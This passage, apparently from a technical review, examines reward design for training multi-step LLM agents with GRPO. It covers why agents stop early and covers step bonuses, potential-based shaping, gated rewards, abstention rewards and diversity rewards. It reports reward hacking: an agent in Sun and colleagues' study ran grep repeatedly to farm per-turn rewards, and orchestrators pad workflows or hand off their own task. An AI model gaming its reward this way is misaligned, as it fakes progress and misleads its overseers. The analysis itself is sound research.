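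The theorem is correct, but it compares only the sizes of the contributions. Zhang, Li and colleagues add that when both rollouts have negative advantages, the shorter one is penalized less. Their formula implies the opposite, because the shorter rollout's contribution is larger, which makes the penalty stronger when the advantage is negative. Division by turns therefore favours short rollouts among those that beat their group's average and long ones among those that fall below it, as does division by tokens.

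Zhang, Li and colleagues support their explanation by reporting that, over the first 20 training steps, rollouts with blank or copied replies consistently had fewer turns than the others. This fits the idea that a bias towards fewer turns would spread laziness as a side effect. But the finding is a correlation, and a lazy agent would probably produce shorter conversations whatever caused its laziness.

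The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, changes three things. It removes the division by the number of turns. It adds a credit for each message based on its measured influence on the next one, averaged over similar messages in other rollouts to reduce noise. It also lets the reasoning agent issue a "restart" command, which discards its earlier work. A restart earns a reward if ignoring that work makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable. The influence and restart signals each have a weight of 0.1 alongside the usual advantage.

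The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, for three sizes of Qwen2.5 model.

| Model size | One agent, GRPO | Two agents, untrained | Two agents, ReMA | Two agents, Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.70% | 30.63% | 42.62% | 48.07% |
| 7 billion | 55.08% | 50.24% | 51.97% | 58.43% |
| 14 billion | 58.05% | 55.41% | 57.24% | 62.49% |

ReMA's training improved average accuracy, although it lowered accuracy on MATH500. The two-agent system still did worse than a single agent after this training, but it did better than a single agent with Dr. MAMR.

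Zhang, Li and colleagues tested each component by training 7-billion-parameter versions with one change undone. Restoring the division by the number of turns cut accuracy from 52.34% to 47.85% on OlympiadBench and from 20% to 13.33% on the 2024 AIME, though the AIME drop is only two problems out of 30. Leaving out the influence credit cut OlympiadBench accuracy slightly more, to 45.31%. The division therefore seems to harm accuracy, but removing it alone is not enough to match the full method. For these tests, the researchers report accuracy rather than how lazy the agents became, so it remains uncertain how much the division contributes to the laziness.

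### More steps, more ways to fail

A long workflow can also earn less reward than a short one simply because it breaks more often. Suppose each of ten steps runs correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the rollout. The workflow then completes about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). If a direct answer is right 70% of the time, the workflow has to be right in about 95% of the rollouts it completes to match it.

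In general, with $n$ steps that each succeed with probability $s$, a workflow that is right with probability $c$ when it completes beats a direct answer with accuracy $d$ only if

$$
s^n c > d.
$$

| Steps, each 97% reliable | Workflow completes | Accuracy needed on completion to match a 70% direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 72% |
| 4 | 89% | 79% |
| 10 | 74% | 95% |
| 12 | 69% | Impossible |

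This is the cause most clearly due to the answer-only reward. The direct answer earns a higher reward on average, so GRPO would reinforce it more even without any quirks in the algorithm. If the designers want only correct answers, favouring the direct answer is the right behaviour.

Reliability may change with practice. Suppose an inexperienced orchestrator writes steps that each work only 90% of the time. A four-step workflow then completes about 66% of the time and scores lower than the direct answer even if every completed run is correct. If practice raised each step's reliability to 99%, the workflow would complete 96% of the time and need only 73% accuracy on completed runs to match the direct answer. But the orchestrator may have stopped writing long workflows by then, leaving it in the kind of poor local optimum described earlier.

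The arithmetic is certain, but its assumptions are harsh because real workflows can often recover from a failed step. FlowSteer's software, for example, reports failed edits so that the orchestrator can repair them. There is also evidence that training on outcomes alone improves recovery. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared agents before and after GRPO training. In one test, they inserted a wrong action and let each model continue from there. Training raised the success rate from 38.6% to 51.3% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling through the ice, and from 22.9% to 38.5% on a multi-turn coding task.

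From the same ordinary positions, the trained model chose a better action than the original model in only 42.8% of cases in FrozenLake and 46.8% in coding. Its advantage appeared late in long attempts, and it shrank or reversed when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns. In these experiments, rewarding the outcome made agents better at long attempts, which is hard to reconcile with any general claim that it teaches them to stop early.

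### Options the model stops trying

GRPO can learn only from what the model tries. If an orchestrator builds a full workflow in 5% of its rollouts, the chance that a group contains no full workflow is 81% for a group of four, 44% for a group of 16 and 4% for a group of 64. GRPO can't learn from such a group that a full workflow would have done better. Each update towards short workflows makes evidence against them rarer. Researchers often track this loss of variety as a fall in *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are.

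Something like this seems to have happened to a search agent in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025). Under plain GRPO, a small Llama model failed to learn to use its tools and instead reasoned briefly and answered. It scored 0.142 on questions that require several linked facts, and 0.212 overall. A change to the training method, called LLDS, stabilized training and got the model to use its tools, though only for a single turn. This raised the scores to 0.255 and 0.374. A further change that encouraged several turns of tool use raised them to 0.343 and 0.427.

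On these numbers, the model could have scored higher by searching than by taking the shortcut. Unstable training also played a part, so the shortcut can't be attributed to lost exploration alone. Search-R1, by contrast, learned to search on every question, so the same basic method can evidently push search agents to either extreme.

Groups in which every rollout earns the same reward cause a related problem, because they teach the model nothing. If each rollout is right with probability $p$, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance of such a "silent" group of size $G$ as

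$$
p^G+(1-p)^G.
$$

If each answer is independently right with probability $p$, the chance that a group of four is all right or all wrong is 12.5% when $p$ is 0.5 and about 81% when $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05. Liu and colleagues note that a model gets no signal to improve from if it never produces a right answer.

When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the rewards don't favour any of them, so such groups tend to preserve the model's habits rather than create new ones. If every rollout solves an easy problem, training doesn't push the model towards or away from verification. If every rollout fails a hard problem, a full workflow that nearly succeeded gets no more credit than a careless guess.

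*DAPO* (2025), a paper on a reinforcement learning system for language models, introduced a common response called *dynamic sampling*. The system discards problems that every rollout solved or every rollout failed, and keeps drawing new ones until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. *DAPO* reports that the number of problems solved by every rollout kept rising during training, and that the model reached the same performance sooner with the filter. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same filter to a search agent.

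The filter avoids wasted updates, but it can't recover what the model might have learned from the discarded groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that the filter biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. An orchestrator might then learn little from the hard problems where long workflows are most useful, which is plausible but still a conjecture.

The filter also changes how strongly training penalises wrong answers relative to rewarding right ones. On a hard problem, almost every right answer is in a group that also contains wrong answers, so the filter keeps it. Many wrong answers are in groups with no right answers, which the filter removes, so the wrong answers that remain carry a larger average penalty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that, on problems the model solves less than half the time, the filter amplifies the advantages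 of wrong answers more than those of right ones. Training then steers the model away from the failures it has seen more than it strengthens the rare successes. This can help or hurt long workflows, depending on which kind of workflow was failing.

### The Conductor, a counterexample

Rewarding the final answer does not always lead to trivial pipelines. Nielsen and colleagues at Sakana AI rewarded the Conductor only for readable workflows and right answers, yet it did not learn to write one-step workflows. The reward did not depend on the number of steps or on whether the workflow contained a check.

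The workflows nevertheless became more elaborate. Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but made little use of strategies such as verification. By the end, it was using planners, prompting workers to share their reasoning, and adding steps to check and refine answers. Its workflows averaged three steps, with a maximum of five. It usually used one or two steps on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and often three or four on LiveCodeBench's programming problems.

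The Conductor also did better than the models it directed. When these workers had generous reasoning limits, it averaged 77.27% on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.78% for GPT-5, the best single worker. Some of the gaps were small. On the 2025 AIME, which has 30 questions, it led by 2.5 percentage points, or less than one question. The lead was clearer when Nielsen and colleagues limited each worker to 4,096 tokens and the least reasoning its settings allowed. The Conductor then averaged 72.35% on four benchmarks, while the best single worker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 64.14%.

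Once the Conductor consistently writes readable workflows, its reward has the same effect under GRPO as an answer-only reward. The reward of 0.5 for a readable workflow with a wrong answer therefore doesn't explain the difference from other pipelines. If four readable workflows earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so the advantages are +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58, as in the pencil example.

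The strength of the workers probably matters more. A call to GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro is less likely to ruin a workflow than a call to a small model, so failures compound more slowly. Nielsen and colleagues say that powerful workers let their system avoid the exploration problem that small models usually face. They didn't test this by training a Conductor from scratch with only weak workers. After they briefly retrained the finished Conductor on random subsets of the workers, it performed well with open models alone, but it had already learned to coordinate strong ones.

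Extra steps may also have been unusually valuable during training, because the same tight limits on tokens and reasoning applied then. A second or third call gave the system more room to reason than a single call allowed. An orchestrator whose executor already reasons at length would gain less from adding a step.

The Conductor's instructions also included four successful workflows from earlier training runs, chosen to vary in their number of steps, so it didn't have to discover multi-step workflows on its own. At least two of these examples ended with a step that checked previous answers. Without the examples, accuracy under the tight limits fell from 64.29% to 54.86% on LiveCodeBench and from 89.33% to 82.00% on MATH500. This is the best-tested of the possible explanations, although the test measured accuracy rather than the number of steps.

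Accuracy on LiveCodeBench also depended on the choice of examples. It was 58.32% when they came from the same kinds of task as the training problems, six points lower than when they came from other tasks. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that familiar examples gave the model a strategy it could simply repeat, while unfamiliar ones encouraged it to explore.

Training still improved performance well beyond what the instructions alone achieved. When GPT-5 replaced the Conductor, with the same set-up and its choice of the three strongest workers, it scored 67.43% on LiveCodeBench, while the trained Conductor scored 83.93%.

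The group size and the format may also have helped. With 64 rollouts per problem, a strategy that appears in 5% of attempts is still present in nearly every group. The Conductor writes its whole plan in one response, so it doesn't decide after each step whether to finish, and there is no turn count to divide by. Nielsen and colleagues didn't vary the group size or the format.

Even so, the Conductor did find a way to do less work itself. In a recurring strategy called "task abdication", it passed its own job to a stronger worker model, for example by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to devise the subtasks and direct the other models.

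## Which reward designs keep an agent from stopping too early?

The later version of *FlowSteer* adds a *structural reward*, which depends on the form of the workflow. The orchestrator earns no reward for a correct answer unless its workflow passes four structural checks, which include containing a verification step and using at least three different operators. The designers must therefore decide in advance what a good workflow contains. Other designs let the agent choose the workflow's structure and change what it is rewarded for besides the answer. Most of the experiments involve agents that call tools or write code rather than orchestrators that build workflows, and few measure how often an agent stops early.

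### Paying or charging for each step

The most obvious way to keep an orchestrator working is to give it a bonus for every step, but this can reward it more for never stopping than for answering. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each step earns a bonus of 0.2. A three-step workflow (Plan, Programmer, Verify) that is right 80% of the time earns 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 on average. An orchestrator that adds Plan ten times, reaches the turn limit and never answers earns 2.

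With a bonus of 0.05, the three-step workflow again earns more than the idle orchestrator, 0.95 to 0.5. But on a problem that the workflow solves only 10% of the time, it earns 0.25, while the idle orchestrator still earns 0.5. The incentive to farm the bonus is therefore strongest on hard problems.

Penalizing each step encourages the agent to stop early. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.2. A three-step workflow that is right 80% of the time earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, while Programmer alone, if right 65% of the time, earns 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45. On a harder problem where the three steps together are right half the time, they earn −0.1, less than the 0 for quitting at once. An extra step increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the penalty.

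Making the per-step penalty tiny doesn't always help, because standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four rollouts all fail, after one, two, three and four steps, the model learns nothing from them under an answer-only reward. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the rewards are −0.01, −0.02, −0.03 and −0.04, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty of 0.2 gives the same advantages. Training then pushes the model towards the quickest failure, however small the penalty, and a step bonus pushes it just as hard towards the slowest. Variants of GRPO that omit the division don't have this problem.

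Researchers saw step bonuses backfire long before language models. In a simulation from the late 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

### Paying for progress

The bicycle would have gained nothing by circling if riding away had cost as much as riding closer had earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, a function that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close the agent is to finishing. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

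$$
F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).
$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 1$, the extra reward is the change in potential.

For the pencil problem, the potential might be 0 at the start, 0.2 once there is a plan, 0.5 once the code has run, 0.8 once a check has confirmed the result, and 0 again when the rollout ends. With $\gamma=1$, the three-step workflow gains 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, then loses 0.8 on finishing, for a total of 0. An orchestrator that finishes right after planning gains 0.2 and then loses it, also for a total of 0. One that keeps repeating Plan gains nothing more, because the potential stays at 0.2.

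The same cancellation happens for any potential. Over a rollout that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),
$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All rollouts of a task start from the same $s_0$. If the final potential is zero, every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy look best.

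The guarantee fails if the potential isn't zero at the end of the episode. Suppose the checked workflow in the example kept its 0.8 on finishing. If it were right 40% of the time, it would earn 1.2 on average, while a direct answer that was right 90% of the time would earn 0.9. The orchestrator would learn to build workflows that look nearly done. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) deals with this requirement for tasks that have a definite end, as pipeline rollouts do.

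An agent can't exploit potential-based shaping for extra reward, but for the same reason shaping can't remove a real incentive to stop early. If a one-step workflow earns the most under the answer-only reward, it still earns the most after shaping. Shaping can still help an agent escape a poor local optimum by giving it some feedback before it first succeeds. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applied the rule to exploration bonuses. In two small grid worlds, converting the bonuses to potential-based form kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could also speed up training.

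Even this benefit disappears under GRPO in its usual form. GRPO sums each rollout's rewards before comparing the total with the rest of its group. With $\gamma=1$, shaping adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every rollout's total, and subtracting the group mean cancels it. Shaping helps only if the training method scores steps separately, so that the step that raised the potential from 0.2 to 0.5 receives its own credit. For software-engineering agents, *SWE-MILE* (2026) attempts to base credit for milestones on a potential.

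### Paying for steps only after a result

A cruder way to prevent farming is to give step bonuses only to rollouts that make some progress. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that fixes bugs in software repositories. The agent searches and edits files over many turns, then submits a patch (a set of code changes). The outcome reward was 10 if the patch passed the tests, 0 if it failed them, −1 if the patch was empty, and −2 if the agent never submitted one. The agent could also earn up to 0.4 per turn for using the right format, making a tool call that ran, and choosing a useful tool.

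When Sun and colleagues added these rewards together, the agent learned to run grep, a text-search command, over and over until it reached the turn limit. This is unsurprising because five turns at 0.4 each cancel the penalty for never submitting, and the agent could almost never earn the reward of 10, since the model fixed only 0.2% of the test problems before reinforcement learning. The total reward kept rising during training while the outcome reward fell. This meets Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold for reward hacking, because the agent ended up worse at the real task than when it started.

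Their remedy, gated reward accumulation, sets the step rewards to zero unless the outcome reward reaches a threshold. The main experiment used a threshold of 0, so the agent could earn step rewards only if it submitted a patch that changed something, whether or not the patch worked. (The published formula, read literally, would also withhold the step rewards from a patch that fails its tests, but the text and the threshold comparison both describe the looser rule.) The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from GitHub.

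| Agent | Submitted a patch | Submitted a patch with changes | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Rewards added together, 100 training steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated rewards, 75 training steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated rewards, 100 training steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate stopped the endless searching, but the agent didn't fix more bugs than before. It mostly learned to submit. At 75 steps, about three quarters of its submissions were empty, compared with 59% before training. An empty patch scores −1 and no patch scores −2, so an agent that can't fix the bug has good reason to submit an empty patch and finish. This is close to premature termination, and the likely cause is the outcome reward rather than the gate. On a second benchmark, which covers Linux kernel crashes, non-empty patches rose from 12% to 42% of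 attempts, but none of them worked.

Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold for keeping step rewards. When it was low enough for every rollout to keep them, the agent collapsed after 75 steps. When a rollout kept them only if its patch passed the tests, the agent improved more slowly than with a threshold of −1, which any submission meets. Patches rarely pass on a task this hard, so the strict threshold removed almost all the step rewards.

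FlowSteer's gate works in the opposite order, so the two designs guard against opposite failures. The table compares their simplest forms, where the outcome gate opens only for a correct answer.

| Rollout | Answer reward waits for structure | Step rewards wait for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One step, right answer | No answer reward | Full answer reward |
| Many steps, wrong answer | Reward for structure only | Nothing |
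| Many steps, right answer | Both rewards | Both rewards |

An outcome gate suits an agent that keeps acting without making progress. It does little to stop an orchestrator from answering too soon, because a lucky one-step answer still earns the full answer reward. It also doesn't completely prevent reward farming. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, an agent that has already edited a file could run grep for another ten turns before submitting and keep the extra reward.

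### Paying for a workflow that runs

The closest of these designs to FlowSteer's setting is FloWright, which trains models to write and run workflows. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, give it a reward with several layers:

$$
h=w_f f+w_v v+w_e e+w_a a+w_c c
$$

For the model that writes the workflow, $f$ is 1 if the software can read the workflow, and $v$ is 1 if it is a valid graph made of available components, whatever its shape. $e$ is 1 if the workflow runs through to a final answer, and $a$ is how correct that answer is, from 0 to 1. The penalty $c$ is minus the fraction of the model's steps that caused a failure, so it lies between −1 and 0. The weights are 0.1 for $f$, 0.1 for $v$, 0.8 for $a$ and 0.1 for $c$. An unreadable workflow earns nothing. If no step fails, a valid workflow earns 0.2 with a wrong answer and 1 with a right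 one.

In the main experiments, $w_e$, the weight on the reward for running without errors, is zero. Guo and colleagues reason that the answer term already covers execution, because a workflow that doesn't run can't produce an answer, and that a separate execution reward would reward workflows that run cleanly but answer wrongly. Trivial workflows are the easiest to run cleanly, so an execution reward could also make oversimplified workflows more attractive.

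They also tested a weight of 0.1 on two sizes of Qwen3.5 model. Over all 44 combinations of dataset and difficulty, a weight of zero was better by 2.24 percentage points for the 4B model and 1.86 for the 9B model. On the four coding combinations, a weight of 0.1 was better by 1.69 points for the 4B model and 2.12 for the 9B model. Execution is a larger part of the work on coding tasks because code has to run before it can pass any tests.

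The other layers of the reward improved accuracy more. Training the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on format and answer alone raised accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points over the untrained system. Adding the reward for validity raised it by another 2.07 points, and adding the penalty for failed steps raised it by 0.69 more, to a final 34.92%. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the workflows became longer or shorter.

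The penalty for failed steps avoids one of the biases described earlier because it depends on the fraction of steps at fault. The penalty for one failed step is 0.1 in a one-step workflow and 0.01 in a ten-step workflow. If every step is equally likely to cause a failure, the expected penalty is the same at any length. A fixed penalty per failure would give long workflows a larger expected penalty and encourage the model to write short ones.

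Still, the pressure to use several steps came from the tasks, since the reward doesn't require more than one. Guo and colleagues found that a single agent did better than a workflow with the same computing budget on two ordinary document benchmarks, scoring 48% against 40.5% on one and 38% against 33% on the other. A model that learned to use one agent on those tasks would have been right to do so. They therefore made the tasks harder, for example by bundling several questions about different documents into one task. On a hardened version of the first benchmark, the workflow scored 51.61% and the single agent 12.33%.

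### Scoring single turns against a known solution

*Klear-AgentForge* (2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, mixes two kinds of training for an 8-billion-parameter agent. In the first, the agent attempts a whole task and earns a reward of 1 if its format is correct and the task succeeds, as judged by the final state of a database or a set of tests. Few attempts at difficult tasks earn this reward, so the developers added a second kind of training for tasks with a known correct sequence of tool calls. The agent sees the task and the calls made so far, and produces only the next response. A tool call earns 1 if the tool's name and every parameter exactly match the known call.

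This turn-level reward is hard to exploit because the agent gets one score for one response and can't earn more by adding turns. It also discourages premature termination, because the agent scores 0 if it gives its final answer when the known solution calls another tool, even if the answer is right. In the pencil problem, if the known solution included a Verify step, the agent would score 0 for finishing as soon as Programmer returned 57.

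Exact matching also gives a score of 0 to equally good alternatives. It works when a task has one correct path, such as changing a particular booking in a database, but workflows rarely have just one. Requiring a single sequence of operators would restrict the workflow more than any structural check.

*Klear-AgentForge* also excludes rollouts that reach the limit on context, steps or time. If these counted as failures, long attempts would fail more often than short ones just because they hit a limit, and training would encourage the agent to finish early. Excluding them removes that pressure, but it also means the agent isn't penalized for working aimlessly until it reaches the limit.

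### Paying an agent to wait

An agent can also stop too early by answering before it has the information it needs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* that rewarding only accuracy makes this worse. They study conversations in which the user reveals a problem bit by bit. A guess at any turn might earn a reward, but waiting never does, so the model learns to attempt a full solution at every turn. Its early guesses stay in the conversation and make the user's later details harder to use.

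Li and colleagues design rewards that encourage the model to wait for more information. In most training conversations, the user eventually reveals the whole problem, and the model earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In a fraction $m$ of rollouts, normally 0.1, the user leaves something out, and the model earns 1 only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". Training starts with complete problems, then splits them into two to five parts. The number of parts increases once the model's reward reaches 80% of its level on complete problems.

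They report two scores. The conversation score is accuracy when the problem arrives in parts, as a percentage of accuracy when all the parts arrive together. The abstention score is how often the model recognizes that it can't answer yet, as judged by GPT-4o. For Qwen3-8B, the conversation score rose from 62.6 to 75.1 and the abstention score from 33.5 to 73.4. The training problems covered only mathematics and code, but both scores also improved on database queries and on choosing actions.

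The most useful evidence comes from varying $m$ with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training | Conversation score | Abstention score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| Accuracy reward only ($m=0$) | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| $m=0.1$ | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| $m=0.2$ | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| $m=0.3$ | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| $m=0.5$ | 27.4 | 92.8 |

With the accuracy reward alone, the model got better at solving problems that arrive in parts, but it waited less often. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that accuracy rewards reinforce answering too early. But the effect is modest and comes from one small model.

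If waiting earns too much reward, the model can score well by abstaining from every problem. Suppose a share $m$ of the problems are incomplete, and the model can't tell which ones but answers complete problems correctly with probability $p$. Always abstaining earns $m$ on average, and always answering earns $(1-m)p$. If $p$ is 0.35, about the untrained model's average accuracy when problems arrive in parts, abstaining earns more once $m$ exceeds 0.26. The conversation score starts to fall sharply when $m$ is between 0.2 and 0.3. The match may be partly luck, since a trained model can often tell the two kinds of problem apart, but weak models and hard problems still call for a small $m$ because a lower $p$ lowers the threshold.

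*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in agents that use tools. When a required value was missing, Qwen3-8B's reasoning identified the missing value 95% of the time, but the model asked the user for it only 65% of the time. In one case, the model's reasoning concluded that it should ask for a phone number, but it then called the tool with an invented one.

StateAlign's outcome reward gives zero for acting before the needed information arrives, and ends the rollout there. For tasks that require a tool call, the full rule is

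$$
R=\gamma^{k-1}\,\alpha\,c
$$

if the agent makes the right call, and zero otherwise. Here $k$ is the step at which the agent makes the call, $\gamma$ is 0.8, $\alpha$ is a factor that reduces the reward for unnecessary calls, and $c$ is 1 if the agent then correctly continues or stops. An agent that asks for the phone number and makes the call on its second step earns 0.8. One that invents a number earns nothing. Other training tasks reward the agent for declining an impossible request, or for replying without another call when the work is already complete.

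The factor of 0.8 penalises each step by shrinking the reward for success instead of subtracting from the total, so any chance of success beats giving up, which earns 0. It can still favour acting early when that sometimes works. A first-step attempt that succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average, slightly more than the 0.58 (0.9 × 0.64) for a third-step attempt that succeeds 90% of the time. StateAlign avoids this where information is missing, because acting too early then always earns zero.

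Lu and colleagues add a second, token-level training signal. A fixed copy of the original model scores each token twice, once in the actual situation and once in a paired situation, such as one where the missing value is available. Training then reinforces tokens that fit the actual situation better and discourages those that fit the paired one better.

The table shows how often Qwen3 models hallucinated tool use in a test where no tool was available.

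| Model size | Before training | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and token signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 49.9% | 54.7% | 44.1% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| 14 billion | 53.9% | 56.9% | 45.0% |

Penalizing premature action did not by itself make the models more careful in this test, but it did help elsewhere. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the outcome reward alone raised accuracy from 66.4% to 71.0% on When2Call, which tests whether a model calls a tool, asks a question or declines when it should, and from 45.5% to 53.0% on a test of multi-turn tool use. Adding the token signal raised these to 72.4% and 55.2%.

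The training tasks probably matter at least as much as the reward. Lu and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with a plain right-or-wrong reward for single actions. After training on the original data, it hallucinated tool use 63.3% of the time in the no-tool test. Training on StateAlign's tasks instead, which include many situations where the right move is to ask, look something up, decline or stop, lowered the rate to 55.6%, slightly below that of the complete method.

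## How is diversity measured and rewarded, and what does it prevent?

Researchers often train models to be diverse, hoping that a model with several ways of working will not settle on one shortcut. They use "diversity" to mean three things: the variety of steps in one workflow, the differences between separate attempts, and the spread of the model's probabilities. A training method can increase one of these while the others stay the same or fall.

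### Three meanings of diversity

*Diversity within a workflow* is the variety of operators or tools in one rollout. *Diversity across rollouts* is how much separate attempts at the same task differ from each other. The spread of the model's probabilities is usually measured as entropy:

$$
H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i
$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model chooses option $i$. A model that always makes the same choice has an entropy of 0. One that chooses evenly among four options has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that gives 97% to a single option and 1% to each of three others has about 0.24 bits.

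Suppose three orchestrators each attempt the pencil problem four times. The third is equally likely to choose any of four small workflows: Programmer alone, Verify alone, Programmer twice, and Verify twice. In its four attempts, it happens to use each once.

| Orchestrator | Different operators in each workflow | Pairs of rollouts with different workflows | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses Plan, Programmer, Verify, Format, in the same words | 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
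| Always uses the same four operators, but chooses evenly among eight wordings of the plan | 4 | 0 of 6 | 3 bits over wordings, 0 over workflows |
| Chooses evenly among the four small workflows | 1 | 6 of 6 | 2 bits |

The third orchestrator scores highest on differences between attempts, but all its workflows are oversimplified. The second has the highest entropy only because it rephrases the same plan.

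FlowSteer defines diversity as a minimum standard for each workflow, which has to pass four structural checks. Identical rollouts can all pass these checks, so the reward gives an orchestrator no reason to try different workflows once it has found one that passes.

### Rewarding several tools in one rollout

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong et al., 2026) rewards diversity within a workflow more explicitly. Its 4-billion-parameter orchestrator, ParaManager, directs three larger models and ordinary tools such as a Python interpreter. It has up to 12 rounds, each with up to four parallel calls. It can finish at any point, and another model then writes the final answer.

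The total reward is the sum of four parts, for a correct answer, the right format, diversity and efficiency. Each part has a maximum of 1. The diversity part is

$$
R_{\text{div}}=\frac12\left(\mathbf 1\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}n_t\ge 1.25\right]+\mathbf 1\big[|\mathcal U|\ge 3\big]\right)
$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $n_t$ is the number of calls in round $t$, and $\mathcal U$ is the set of different tools in the rollout, leaving out the one that submits the answer. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An orchestrator therefore earns half the reward for averaging at least 1.25 calls per round and the other half for using at least three tools.

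In one published example, ParaManager first called an agent that writes code and another that samples several solutions. In the next round, it called the coding agent again, along with a reviewer, and then submitted the answer. This rollout would earn the full diversity reward, while an orchestrator that finished immediately would earn none.

The incentive is strong, because the full diversity reward is worth as much as a correct answer. A correct direct answer in the right format and within budget earns 3, while a correct answer that also meets both diversity conditions earns 4. GRPO would favour the second even if every rollout in the group were correct. (A wrong answer that meets both conditions earns 3 as well, which gives the orchestrator some reason to pad its workflows.)

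Yuan and colleagues trained the orchestrator with and without this diversity reward. Without it, the number of different tools per rollout dropped quickly and stayed low, and accuracy levelled off early. With it, the orchestrator kept using more tools and reached a higher accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence that the reward prevents workflows from becoming too uniform in a real pipeline. The tool count is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the reward encourages using several tools and should raise the count whether or not the extra tools help. However, the accuracy curve shows performance during training, and the benchmark comparisons remove other parts of the system but not the diversity reward.

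One of those comparisons does support the idea behind the reward, that parallel calls are useful. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell from 70.48% to 66.48% when the orchestrator had to make its calls one at a time. However, this doesn't show that the orchestrator needed a reward to learn to make parallel calls.

The diversity reward also seems to depend on how the model is trained before reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues first trained it on 4,470 successful example rollouts, selected so that no single tool dominated. When they skipped this stage, the model stopped using tools and answered directly in a single turn. They explain that without it, the model rarely writes tool calls that run, so it seldom benefits from trying. The diversity reward was presumably in place during this run but didn't prevent the collapse, probably because GRPO can't reinforce successful tool use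 that almost never appears in a group.

After the full training, ParaManager spread its calls almost evenly over the three models (34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%), whereas the untrained model sent most of them to one. We can't credit the diversity reward alone for this change, because the example rollouts were already balanced. The even split also doesn't show that attempts at the same task differ, because ParaManager would produce the same percentages if it called all three models in the same way every time.

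### Penalizing repeated roles

A designer can also discourage repetition instead of rewarding variety. Lin, Zhao and Shi (2025), in *(P)rior(D)yna(F)low*, do this for workflows made of roles such as Algorithm Designer, Programming Expert and Test Engineer. They don't train a language model. Instead, their system, PriorDynaFlow, keeps a table of scores $Q(s,a)$, which estimate how useful it is to hand over from role $s$ to role $a$. After each handover, the system updates the score:

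$$
Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(a,a')\Big]
$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the handover, $\alpha$ sets how fast the scores change, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The language model in the current role then chooses the next role from the highest-scoring options, plus an occasional random one.

With the default settings, running a role subtracts 10 from the reward, and running the same role twice in succession subtracts another 10. Each role adds back up to 5, depending on how often it has been part of a successful workflow. Completing the task adds 100. If every role has a success rate of 80%, each one subtracts a net 6. Three successful workflows would receive the totals below, which leave out discounting and a separate penalty for the number of connections, both of which favour short workflows further.

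| Workflow | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Programming Expert | 94 |
| Programming Expert, Code Reviewer, Test Engineer | 82 |
| Programming Expert twice, then Test Engineer | 72 |

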